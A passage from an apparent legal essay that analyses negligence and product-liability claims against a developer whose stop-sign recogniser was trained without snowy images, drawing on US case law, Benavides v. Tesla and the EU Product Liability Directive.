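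Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused an injury the law compensates. To prove causation, they must show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness and that the link between the two is not too remote, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. They must show that each element is more likely than not. Because the claim requires an injury, a company that sells a recogniser unable to find snowy signs is not liable in negligence until a missed sign injures somebody.

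A carmaker or parts supplier can rarely deny that it owed a duty of care. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court held that a manufacturer's duty extends beyond the immediate buyer to anyone whose injury it could reasonably foresee (Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). A pedestrian crossing at a junction with a stop sign is clearly such a person. The dispute is therefore likely to be about breach and causation.

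### The argument for fault

The case against the company has four premises:

1. Snow was an ordinary condition where the company sold its recogniser.
2. Competent developers know that a network can fail in conditions missing from its training data.
3. The company could have afforded a precaution, such as collecting winter images.
4. The precaution would have prevented the crash.

If snow was ordinary, the failure was predictable and the remedy was affordable, the company breached its duty. If the remedy would also have prevented the crash, the breach caused the harm. The company can dispute each of these premises, and some of its objections are good.

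### Snow in Minneapolis, snow in Phoenix and a stop sign for jets

The company could accept that snow is ordinary but reply that this sign was not, because wet snow had frozen over its left half at dusk and no list of conditions would have included that. Koopman agrees that unusual situations are effectively infinite in number, but he thinks the question is whether a developer has dealt with enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable. A company could argue that it had if it trained on several hundred snow-covered signs and still missed this one, but not if it trained on none, because it would have done nothing about this whole group of situations.

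Calling the sign an "edge case" does not excuse the company either. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. By that definition, snowy signs in Minneapolis were edge cases for this recogniser only because the company chose training images that included few of them.

What counts as ordinary depends on where people use the product. Minneapolis has snow every winter, so a developer selling there has to plan for it. Snow hardly ever settles in Phoenix, so a robotaxi company that operates only within the city could reasonably leave it out of its training data, as long as it keeps its cars off the road on the rare day it snows. A company that sells cars to private buyers in Phoenix has a weaker excuse, because its customers can drive in a few hours to Flagstaff, where winters are snowy. Rain is infrequent in Phoenix but falls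 every year, and Koopman uses rain in the desert as an example of a condition that developers should add to their training data once they discover it.

Koopman has also seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. A developer of cars for public roads could easily overlook this, and few juries would blame it. But if the same developer supplied driverless shuttles to a naval air station, crossing jets would be routine there, and one visit would reveal them. Its sign recogniser would probably detect the sign if it looked like any other stop sign. The gap would more likely be in the software that watches for crossing traffic, which may never have been trained on aircraft.

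### What the company should have known

The company might say it honestly believed its recogniser would cope with snow. That belief has some basis, because large pretrained models handle some conditions absent from their later training. The best detector Mahin and colleagues tested did as well, on average, in fog as in clear weather.

Honest belief is not a defence, because the law compares the company with a reasonable developer. Choi explains that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a commonly used technique, but need not adopt research that is not yet established in practice. The risk of failure outside the training distribution is basic knowledge in machine learning. The company could also have checked its belief about snow with the winter test described earlier, which takes only about 60 hours of driving. Without test results, it did not take much care, even if it had some reason for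 optimism.

A court has to judge a company by what it knew or should have known when it made its decisions. This protects a developer whose product failed in a way that researchers discovered only later, but it gives little protection to a company that in 2026 sold a recogniser trained only on clear-weather images.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. If the company tests its recogniser in snow and finds that it misses 70% of signs, an injured person's lawyer will show the result to the jury. This gives the company a reason not to test, but a weaker one when the condition is ordinary, because the company is liable for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. Ramakrishnan is writing about large general-purpose models, whose risks are often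 new and poorly understood. A developer that avoids looking for such a risk has a better chance of convincing a jury that nobody could have known about it.

### "Missed signs in snow" or "this misreading of this sign"

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on how precisely the court describes it, and two accurate descriptions of the same failure can lead to opposite answers. The injured person will say that the recogniser missed a stop sign in snow, which anyone could have predicted. The company will say that nobody could have predicted that a ridge of ice along the upper left edge of one sign, lit from behind by a street lamp, would lower the confidence score to 0.48 when the threshold was 0.50.

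US courts generally favour the broader description of the harm when they decide whether a defendant was careless. Abungu repeats an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because they created the same range of foreseeable dangers. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise says only the category of harm has to be foreseeable, and gives collisions as an obvious category for autonomous vehicles.

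A description can also be too broad. If "software sometimes makes mistakes" were enough, the foreseeability requirement would exclude no harm from software. A sensible description is one the developer could have acted on. Engineers cannot collect training data for a single future misreading, nor can they work out what to collect from the fact that software makes mistakes. They can collect data on "stop signs partly covered by snow", and they would use the same description in their list of test conditions.

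Foreseeability comes up again under proximate cause, where juries look more closely at what happened to the particular victim. According to Abungu, a claim can fail at this stage because the type of injury, the chain of events or the person hurt was unforeseeable. If the car runs the snowy stop sign and hits a cyclist, that is exactly the risk that made the missing data dangerous. But if the car hits a pole and cuts off the electricity, and someone two streets away falls down a dark staircase, a jury could well decide that the company is not responsible for the fall.

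### Unpredictability as a developer's choice

Some legal scholars think AI makes foreseeability much harder to prove. Abungu summarises Yavar Bathaee's argument that if the people who built a system cannot foresee what it will do, the law cannot expect a reasonable person to. Abungu replies that the unpredictability comes from the developers' own decisions. They could use simpler methods whose workings people can follow, such as short decision trees or written rules. They choose large neural networks because these are more accurate, and accept that nobody can fully explain or predict the output. Abungu argues that a developer should not escape liability because of a drawback it chose to accept.

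One objection is that some unpredictability is unavoidable, whatever the developer chooses. Abungu finds this persuasive but incomplete, since different choices could still reduce the unpredictability. For sign recognition, the objection is stronger than Abungu allows. A recogniser built from written rules would also fail in snow, probably more often, so it is hard to call the choice of a neural network careless. Abungu's reply is much more convincing when applied to training data. The company could have included some snowy images and had a network that was just as accurate in clear weather and more reliable in snow.

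Abungu proposes that courts keep the present rules on foreseeability wherever these already let injured people make their case. At the duty stage, courts would replace detailed inquiries into the facts with a broad category, under which a developer owes a duty to anyone who suffers personal injury through the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) or malfunction of its autonomous agent. They would still examine the facts closely when deciding breach and proximate cause.

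The reform would matter most in states such as New York, where courts examine the particular facts before deciding whether a duty exists. Abungu imagines an AI agent that schedules hospital operations and wrongly gives low priority to a heart patient, who dies. Under the New York approach, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this error, and a judge might dismiss the claim before a jury heard it. Under Abungu's approach, the death falls within the category and the case continues, though the jury could still find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

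Critics of such reforms fear that liability would have no clear limit. Abungu discusses Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating's objection that liability for unforeseeable harms is unlikely to make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Another concern is that developers would hold back useful products. Abungu answers that the proposal covers only personal injury from autonomous agents, and that developers could still contest breach and proximate cause. This is a fair answer to the fear of unlimited liability, although a developer that wins before a jury still has to pay for a longer case.

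The proposal would make little difference to the stop-sign company. Abungu defines autonomous agents as systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Software that draws boxes around signs does not fit that definition, though a driverless car using the recogniser comes closer to fitting it. In either case, courts have recognised manufacturers' duties to other road users for a century, and snow in Minneapolis is foreseeable under any of the approaches.

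### Comparing the cost of data with the harm avoided

US courts often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Herbosch applies the test to further training of an AI system. Developers cannot improve a system without limit, and at some point more training costs more than it is worth.

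The figures in this example are invented. Suppose winter data would cost the company $5 million. Without it, the company should expect 25 crashes at snowy stop signs over the life of the product, each costing $1 million in injuries and damage. Training on the winter data would prevent half of them. The expected saving is 25 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $12.5 million, so leaving out the data would be negligent on this test. The data would be worth buying as long as it prevented more than 5 of the 25 crashes.

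The table shows how the answer changes with other figures.

| Situation | Cost of data | Expected harm avoided | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 expected crashes, half preventable | $5 million | $12.5 million | Yes |
| Only a 30% chance that the data works at all | $5 million | $3.75 million | No |
| The first fifth of the data, which prevents 9.5 crashes | $1 million | $9.5 million | Yes |
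| The rest of the data, which prevents 3 more | $4 million | $3 million | No |
| Phoenix, with 0.2 expected crashes, half preventable | $5 million | $0.1 million | No |

Splitting the data into parts matters because the first images of a new condition usually help most, as Xu found with night images. On these figures, spending the full $5 million on winter images was better than spending nothing, but the last $4 million was not worth spending, so a company that stopped after the first $1 million took reasonable care.

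A company can be careless even when it does not know whether more data would help. In the second row, buying the whole dataset at once loses $1.25 million on average. But suppose the company could first run a $200,000 trial that would reliably show whether winter images help. There is a 30% chance that they do, in which case the company would spend $5 million to avoid $12.5 million of harm. The trial is therefore worth 0.3 × $7.5 million − $0.2 million, or $2.05 million on average. If such a trial was available, the company was careless not to run it, even if declining to buy the whole dataset at once was reasonable.

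The company might also argue that its recogniser saves lives in clear weather, and that collecting winter data would have delayed this benefit. If a year's delay meant 10 more crashes in clear weather, the true cost of the data would be $15 million, more than the $12.5 million it saves. This argument is serious because negligence law counts a product's benefits to other people. But the company could have started selling the recogniser straight away with software that switched it off in snow, and added winter training a year later.

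The figures must be the ones a reasonable company would have estimated before the sale. If 25 crashes happened but a careful estimate would have been 4, the expected saving was only $2 million and the company was not negligent. A company cannot rely on a low estimate that it never made, or on one that ignored the local climate.

Not everyone accepts that reasonable care comes down to this calculation. Abungu cites Keating's view that people should prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even where the cost exceeds the measurable benefit. Juries usually decide what was reasonable, and they do not have to use the formula. A jury might find it careless to leave snow out of the training data even if including it would have cost about as much as the harm it was expected to prevent, particularly if the victims were pedestrians who gained nothing from the product.

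### What industry custom and published standards prove

If every competitor also trained only on clear days, the company could present this as evidence, though not proof, that its practice was reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court found the tugs unfit for the voyage because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Choi and Abungu both say the same principle applies to AI developers.

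Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers by customary practice, as they often judge doctors, because AI methods change quickly and experts disagree about them. A developer would then not be negligent if it followed a recognised school of thought, even a minority one. This standard is more lenient, but the stop-sign company would probably still fail it. Developers disagree about how best to train for snow, but no recognised school holds that a product for year-round use needs no training or testing in snow.

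Choi says that following a published standard can likewise be persuasive evidence of reasonable care, though it is not automatic proof. Breaking a safety law can establish carelessness by itself, but breaking a voluntary standard does not unless a law has adopted it. How much compliance proves also depends on what the standard covers. Passing a braking test on a dry road does not show that a car can stop safely on snow. Many AI standards are also vague. Choi notes that NIST's risk framework leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgment, so a company could follow it and still choose ones that are easy to meet.

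### Whether the precaution would have worked

The company's best defence may be that winter data would not have prevented this crash. Koopman warns that training to fix a particular failure sometimes does not work, and cites a news report about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Ahmed and colleagues also recovered little of their sign detector's lost recall when they retrained it on impaired images.

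The retraining experiment described earlier could provide evidence of causation. If adding snowy images prevents seven misses in nine, their absence more likely than not caused this miss. If it prevents only half, the claim fails, because the standard requires more than half. With ten networks on each side, chance could easily move the result above or below half, so both parties would want many more runs.

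As well as pointing to the missing winter data, an injured person can argue that the company should have switched the recogniser off in snow or clearly warned drivers that it did not work there. The question is then whether the driver would have seen the sign and stopped if they had known they could not rely on the recogniser. If snow hid the sign completely, better training would not have helped, but a warning several junctions earlier might have made the driver slow down.

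Any of this is hard to prove when the company holds the training data and the software. Abungu points out that US courts have sometimes required a defendant to disprove causation when its own conduct had deprived the injured person of evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. Nobody saw how it happened, partly because there was no lifeguard, so the court shifted the burden of proof to the motel. A company that deleted its training set after a crash, or never recorded what was in it, might also have to disprove causation. Herbosch thinks careful developers should keep accurate logs of how their systems perform.

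Ramakrishnan would help injured people differently, by sending a case to the jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong when a model clearly falls short of the safe performance that people are entitled to expect. If courts extended this idea to narrow systems such as sign recognisers, missing a clean stop sign in daylight would probably qualify. Missing a sign half covered in snow is a less clear case, because people may not expect software to read it.

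### The tumour detector and the definition of an image

Several businesses contribute to a car's perception system, and each may say that another was responsible for making it work in snow. Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024), in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, analyse this problem using a hypothetical tumour detector that its developers trained and tested on uniformly lit images. A doctor uses it on a picture taken with a bright light in the room. The software misses a cancer, the patient dies, and the family sues the doctor.

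The developers could have defined the detector's input as "images" or as "uniformly lit images". If the definition is "images", the software should work in any lighting, and they had to train on varied lighting or correct for it. In that case, the doctor can say she used the software as intended and had no reason to worry about a lamp. If the definition is "uniformly lit images", the lighting was her responsibility. The developers may have chosen the definition to reduce costs or increase sales, or may never have thought about lighting.

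Selbst and colleagues argue that a court should not simply accept the developers' definition, because it amounts to a claim about who is to blame. The court should ask what each party could reasonably have known and done. It might find that the doctor acted reasonably, or that nobody could have foreseen the problem. It might also find that hospitals can take better photographs more cheaply than developers can prepare for every kind of lighting, which would be a reason to hold the hospital responsible.

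The stop-sign company faces the same choice between "road images" and "road images in clear weather". But a driver cannot clear the snow from every sign, whereas a doctor can turn off a lamp and take another picture. The driver can only watch for signs unaided, and only if they know the recogniser has stopped working. The company could train the recogniser on snowy images or make it switch off, so it can usually prevent the harm more easily than the driver can. Writing "clear weather" in a technical document does not change this if the company knows carmakers will fit the recogniser to cars for Minneapolis.

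Whether the data supplier was at fault depends on what the company ordered. If the company ordered 100,000 road images and the supplier delivered clear ones with accurate descriptions, the supplier did its job. If the order specified 10% snowy images and the supplier delivered none, the supplier was at fault. The company was probably careless too, because it could have checked a random sample. If 10% of the images had shown snow, a sample of 50 would have had only a 0.5% chance of containing none.

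The carmaker decides which recogniser to buy, where to sell the car and what to tell drivers. Herbosch says that whoever deploys an AI system has to choose one suited to the task. A carmaker that knowingly fits a clear-weather recogniser to a car for snowy regions, with nothing to switch it off, is therefore at fault even if the supplier was honest. If the supplier hid the limitation, the carmaker has a better defence, but a court could still ask why it never tested the car on stop signs in winter. Buick made a similar argument in *MacPherson*, where the defective part was a wheel bought from another manufacturer. It lost because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect.

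A driver supervising a driver-assistance system still has to watch the road. A driver who missed a readable sign while looking at a phone was careless, but a driver on an unfamiliar road may have done nothing wrong if snow hid the sign from them as well. Herbosch sees a case for slightly relaxing the standard for people who oversee automated systems during routine tasks, because humans are bad at paying constant attention when they rarely need to act. A passenger in a driverless car has no duty to watch for signs.

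A driver's inattention does not usually free a driver-assistance company from liability, because inattentive drivers are among the most foreseeable problems the company has to deal with. Courts in most US states can divide the damages between the driver and the company.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can leave a responsibility gap. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control it or predict what it will do. Matthias argued that when a machine changes its own behaviour through learning, it can become impossible for anyone to predict, so blaming the maker or operator would be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame. Abungu describes legal scholars who reason similarly, such as Mark Chinen, who argues that a system's independent development can break the link between any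 human decision and the harm the system causes.

A coverage gap that the developer knew about, or should have known about, is a weak example of a failure for which nobody is responsible. The company's engineers cannot say which snowy signs their recogniser will miss, but they could have measured that it misses about 70 in every 100. A carmaker that fits weak brakes cannot say which customers will crash either, and nobody thinks this excuses it. The company also controlled the relevant decisions, because its employees chose the images, stated the conditions of use and decided not to test in winter. If the recogniser's weights stay fixed after the sale, it does not develop independently in a way that could break the link between those decisions and its failures.

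Matthias's argument is stronger when a system continues to learn from its customers' cars. Suppose the recogniser adjusts itself to match what drivers do, and most drivers in one town roll through a stop sign. The recogniser might gradually learn to ignore similar signs elsewhere. Choi would reject the defence that the model had acted on its own, because the developer is responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. Here the missing control would be a test of each update before it reached customers.

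If the company had tested every update thoroughly and still missed the problem, it might have taken all reasonable care. In that case, the injured person would have no negligence claim against anyone and would have to rely on insurance or product liability law.

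## When a gap in the training data makes a product defective

Unlike negligence, product liability depends on whether the product was safe enough, not on how its makers behaved. If the stop-sign recogniser was defective when the company sold it, the company cannot defend itself by showing that its engineers worked carefully and expected the recogniser to cope with snow.

The injured person still has to prove a defect, and a crash alone does not prove one. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the rules in Florida. The product must have been defective or unreasonably dangerous, the defect must have existed when the product left the manufacturer, and it must have caused the injury. The order comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a death caused by a Tesla that ran a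 stop sign while using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system.

US courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. A car is a product, so an injured person can at least sue over a car that contains the recogniser.

### Manufacturing defects, design defects and failures to warn

A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, like a car that leaves the factory with a cracked camera lens. It has a design defect if the maker built it as intended but the design is too dangerous. It is defective for failure to warn if it lacks adequate warnings about a danger that users would not otherwise recognise.

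If an error during installation corrupts the weights of the sign-recognition network in one car, that car has a manufacturing defect. If every copy of the network misses snow-covered signs because the company trained the network only on images from clear days, the defect is in the design. If the company also told nobody about the problem, the product also has a warning defect.

The classification is harder when a dataset falls short of its specification. Suppose the engineers specified 10% snowy images, but a filtering mistake removed them all. An injured person could call this a manufacturing defect, because the engineers designed a recogniser trained on snowy images and the company sold a different one, much as a factory might use weaker steel than the drawings require. That claim would be easier to prove, because the company's specification would be the standard and the injured person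 would not have to show that another design was better.

The main objection to treating a gap in the training data as a manufacturing defect is that every copy of the recogniser has the same weights. Florida courts limit manufacturing defects to cases where something goes wrong in making a particular item, not those where the whole product line has the defect. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* suggested that mistakes in developing AI software could be manufacturing defects, and asked the court to leave the question open because the technology was so new. Judge Beth Bloom refused and dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because the plaintiffs had no evidence that the car's Autopilot differed from Tesla's intended design.

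Someone suing over the missing 10% would have that evidence but could still lose, because the mistake affected every copy and a court that followed the Florida wording would probably treat the missing images as a design defect. This part of the rule fits training data badly. A bad batch of steel can weaken every car a factory builds in a month, and most people would still call that a manufacturing problem.

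If the company never planned to include snow, the manufacturing claim has no basis, because the recogniser is what the company intended to build. Choosing a clear-weather dataset is a design decision, like choosing a camera, because it determines how every copy behaves. A company could therefore avoid manufacturing claims by never writing a specification for its data, but it would gain little. The design claim would remain, and the missing specification would look careless in a negligence case.

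### What consumers expect and what a safer design would cost

Florida courts use two tests for a design defect, and an injured person can rely on either or both. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

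Consumers' expectations of the recogniser depend heavily on how the company markets it. If the company advertises that it "reads stop signs all year round", a buyer in Minneapolis will expect it to find a sign that is half covered in snow, especially if the buyer can read the sign from the driving seat. Hardly anyone would expect it to find one that is completely hidden. If the company makes no claims about weather, jurors have little basis for judging what consumers would expect, because most people have no clear idea of what a neural network can do in snow.

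Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that ordinary consumers would not have expected safety features that few cars had in 2019. This is a fair point about features, but consumers mostly form expectations about results. A buyer who has never heard of training data can still expect a stop-sign recogniser to work in winter.

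The risk-utility test resembles the cost comparison that courts use for negligence, but courts use it to compare two designs rather than to decide what the company should have done. The injured person has to identify a safer design that was practicable when the company sold the product. The table lists three candidates, based on assumed sales of 100,000 recognisers and the earlier invented figure of 25 expected crashes in snow at $1 million each.

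| Alternative design | Extra cost | Crashes prevented | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on winter images | $5 million | 12.5 | $12.5 million |
| Adding a $400 lidar to every car | $40 million | 15 | $15 million |
| Switching the recogniser off in snow | $1 million | 10 | $10 million |

On these figures, winter training and the switch-off are both reasonable alternatives, but the lidar is reasonable only if it also prevents other kinds of crash, such as collisions with pedestrians at night. The figure for the switch-off accounts for the snowy signs the recogniser would have found if left on.

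The injured person needs to prove only one alternative, and the switch-off may be the easiest. A jury can understand it without knowing how a network learns, and an expert can demonstrate it without the company's training data. But it would not help the injured person if the driver was watching the road and could not see the sign either. In that case, it would be better to argue for winter training if the camera could see part of the sign, or for a stored map of stop signs if it could see none of it.

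The alternative must also have been available when the manufacturer made the product. Florida law requires juries to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge at that time, not when the injury happened. This rule would not help a company that in 2026 sold a recogniser trained only on clear-weather images, because collecting images of stop signs in winter required no new technology.

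### When retraining makes other cases worse

The company could object that training on snow would have made its recogniser worse at something else. Retraining reduced the precision of the sign detector that Ahmed and colleagues tested, and Pettersen and Zhu's cone detector tolerated less snow after further training on simulated bad weather. The business groups supporting Tesla similarly argue that automatic braking that responded to hazards outside the car's lane would also have responded to hazards that were not there, possibly causing rear-end collisions.

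Courts should take this objection seriously, because an alternative design has to be safer overall. In the earlier example of a car that approaches 1,000 stop signs a year, 50 of them in snow, the recogniser misses 35 signs in snow. If it finds 99% of the others, it misses 9.5 in clear weather. If retraining raises recall in snow to 80%, it prevents 25 misses a year. Recall in clear weather could fall from 99% to about 96.4% before the extra misses cancelled the benefit.

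An injured person's expert should therefore test the retrained recogniser in clear weather too, and count false alarms. If recall in clear weather fell to 95%, the retrained version would miss more signs over the year than the original. The company could still have avoided this trade-off by keeping the original network for clear weather and using the retrained one only in snow. A second network would take up more memory, but the car would need to run only one at a time.

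### Products that are safer than human drivers on average

A driverless car might crash less often than human drivers overall but still do badly in snow. Its maker could argue that a court should not call the car defective, since people would be worse off without it. In *Benavides*, Tesla and its supporters make the related argument that large verdicts over driver-assistance features will discourage companies from offering them.

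Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers cause 90 crashes in clear weather and 10 in snow. A driverless car covering the same distance in the same conditions causes 20 in clear weather and 40 in snow. It causes 40% fewer crashes in total, but four times as many in snow. If the car were not used in snow and people drove those miles instead, the total number of crashes would fall from 60 to 30.

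The risk-utility test compares the car with a safer version of the same car, so a comparison with human drivers does not settle whether it is defective. A car whose airbags fail in cold weather may be safer than one with no airbags, but the manufacturer still has to explain why it did not fit airbags that work in winter. The comparison with human drivers is a much stronger objection if no practicable change would reduce total crashes. The car should then pass the risk-utility test, although it might still fail the consumer-expectation test if its maker promised that it could handle snow.

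### When "may not work in snow" is enough

A warning is most useful when the danger is rare and the user can recognise and avoid it. If the company sold its recogniser only in Phoenix, a warning to watch for signs in snow might well be enough, because drivers would rarely need to act on it. A warning may also be all the company can offer when snow completely hides a sign and no feasible design could detect it.

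In Minneapolis, the same warning would apply for months each year. Drivers would have to ignore the product for much of the winter, and they would get no signal when it missed a sign. The warning also wouldn't reach the pedestrian at the junction. US courts generally do not accept a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. If the company could have trained on winter images or made the recogniser switch off automatically in snow, the warning "may not work in snow" is a weak defence to a design claim.

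The wording of a warning can also be inadequate. In *Benavides*, messages on the car's screen told the driver to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Bloom held that these were closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. "May not work in snow" has the same fault. A better warning would be "This system misses most snow-covered stop signs. Relying on it in snow can cause a fatal crash."

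Tesla's owner's manual mentioned injury and death, and told drivers to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. The driver never read it. In Florida this usually defeats a claim that a warning was inadequate, because better wording would have made no difference. Bloom still left the question to the jury, because the plaintiffs' expert said the electronic manual was hard to access. A company that put its snow warning several menus deep on a touchscreen could face the same argument.

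Manufacturers do not have to warn of obvious dangers. Tesla argued that everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without watching the road. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether that danger was obvious. The evidence included Tesla's survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. That is too few to show what an ordinary driver believed, but the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's public claims also supported Bloom's point. Similarly, drivers may guess that a camera works less well in snow without realising that it misses 70% of the signs.

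### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which had taken the car to 62 mph (100 km/h), above Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

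Neither side disputed that the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It was dark and most of the road was unlit, so the perception system had worked in adverse conditions. But the car gave no audible warning and did not brake. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic braking.

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) describes the plaintiffs' three theories of design defect, which were that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, monitored drivers' attention more closely, and made the car brake for objects outside its lane. None of these theories required the jury to find that the cameras or the neural network had missed anything. The braking claim concerned what the car should do after detecting an object.

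The argument about where drivers could use Autopilot is the most relevant to the stop-sign company. Tesla told drivers in the manual to use Autosteer only on certain roads, but the software let them use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already operated only on the roads it was designed for, which was evidence that a reasonable alternative existed. A recogniser has the same weakness if the manual warns against using it in snow but the software lets it run there anyway.

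Tesla replied that the experts had not identified any car from 2019 with all the features they wanted, and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. It also argued that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (300 metres) if he had looked up.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that a driver who was 67% at fault would receive nothing in most states. Benavides Leon and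 Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not bar their claims.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

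*Benavides* shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a crash even when an inattentive driver was mostly to blame. It is a poor precedent for a claim about missing training images, though there may not yet be a better one. The plaintiffs' closest argument to such a claim was that mistakes in AI development could be manufacturing defects, and they lost that argument before trial.

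### Proving the defect and its cause in court

Under Florida law, a plaintiff needs an expert to prove a design defect, and courts elsewhere have similar requirements for complicated software. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed a Tesla driver's claim that a faulty touchscreen had caused her to lose control, because she had no expert to support it. A person hit at a snowy junction would likewise need an expert to explain why the recogniser missed the sign.

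Even an expert may be unable to separate the causes. Mary Cummings, an expert for the *Benavides* plaintiffs, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own, because it was hard to see from outside how the systems depended on one another. The design claim survived because she and another expert had also identified problems that did not depend on the answer, such as the lack of limits on where drivers could use Autopilot. An injured person therefore has another reason to argue that the recogniser should have switched off in snow.

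In Florida, the defect must more likely than not have been a substantial factor in causing the injury, though it need not be the only cause or even the main one. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must rule for the manufacturer without sending the case to the jury. Expert testimony that training on winter data might have helped is therefore not enough. The retraining experiment could provide better evidence, if the court orders the company to hand over its data and software.

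Florida courts sometimes help an injured person by presuming that a product was defective. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017. The presumption would be harder to obtain for a recogniser that missed a half-covered sign, because an explosion is plainly abnormal, while even a well-trained recogniser will miss some signs in snow.

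### The EU Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 product liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Cars placed on the market by that date stay under the 1985 rules. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so no court has yet applied it to a perception system.

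The directive counts software as a product, so the company is a manufacturer even if it supplies only code. It is also the manufacturer of a component, and an injured person can claim against it, the carmaker or both. The firm that supplied the training images is probably safe from such a claim, because the car contains the network's weights, not the images.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. If the product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. These rules favour someone injured by a recogniser sold for winter use, and the directive does not require them to identify an alternative design. A court cannot call the recogniser defective solely because a better one exists, so a competitor's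 higher recall in snow would not prove a defect by itself.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

If the injured person presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The company might have to reveal how many training images showed snow and how the recogniser scored in winter tests, but it probably would not have to hand over every image. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as 12,000 unsorted photographs.

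The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction causes the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

For someone suing over a dataset with no snow, the most useful presumption of defectiveness is probably the one that applies when the defendant refuses to disclose evidence. The presumption for breaking a mandatory safety rule helps less, because most standards for training data are voluntary and Article 10 of the AI Act does not apply directly to cars. A third presumption covers obvious malfunctions in ordinary circumstances. Driving past a clean stop sign in daylight would surely qualify, but it is easier to dispute whether missing a half-covered sign does, although snow is an ordinary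 circumstance in Finland.

Once the injured person has proved a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. For example, a collision at a junction is typical of a recogniser that misses stop signs. If technical complexity makes the defect or its causal link to the damage excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure, the injured person only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it.

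The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that slush had covered the lens or that versions trained on snowy images missed the same sign just as often. European law differs most from US law when the evidence is inconclusive. If retraining experiments showed that snowy images would have prevented about half of such misses, the injured person would lose in Florida, but a European court that had presumed causation would probably find that the company had not rebutted the presumption.

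#### The state-of-the-art defence

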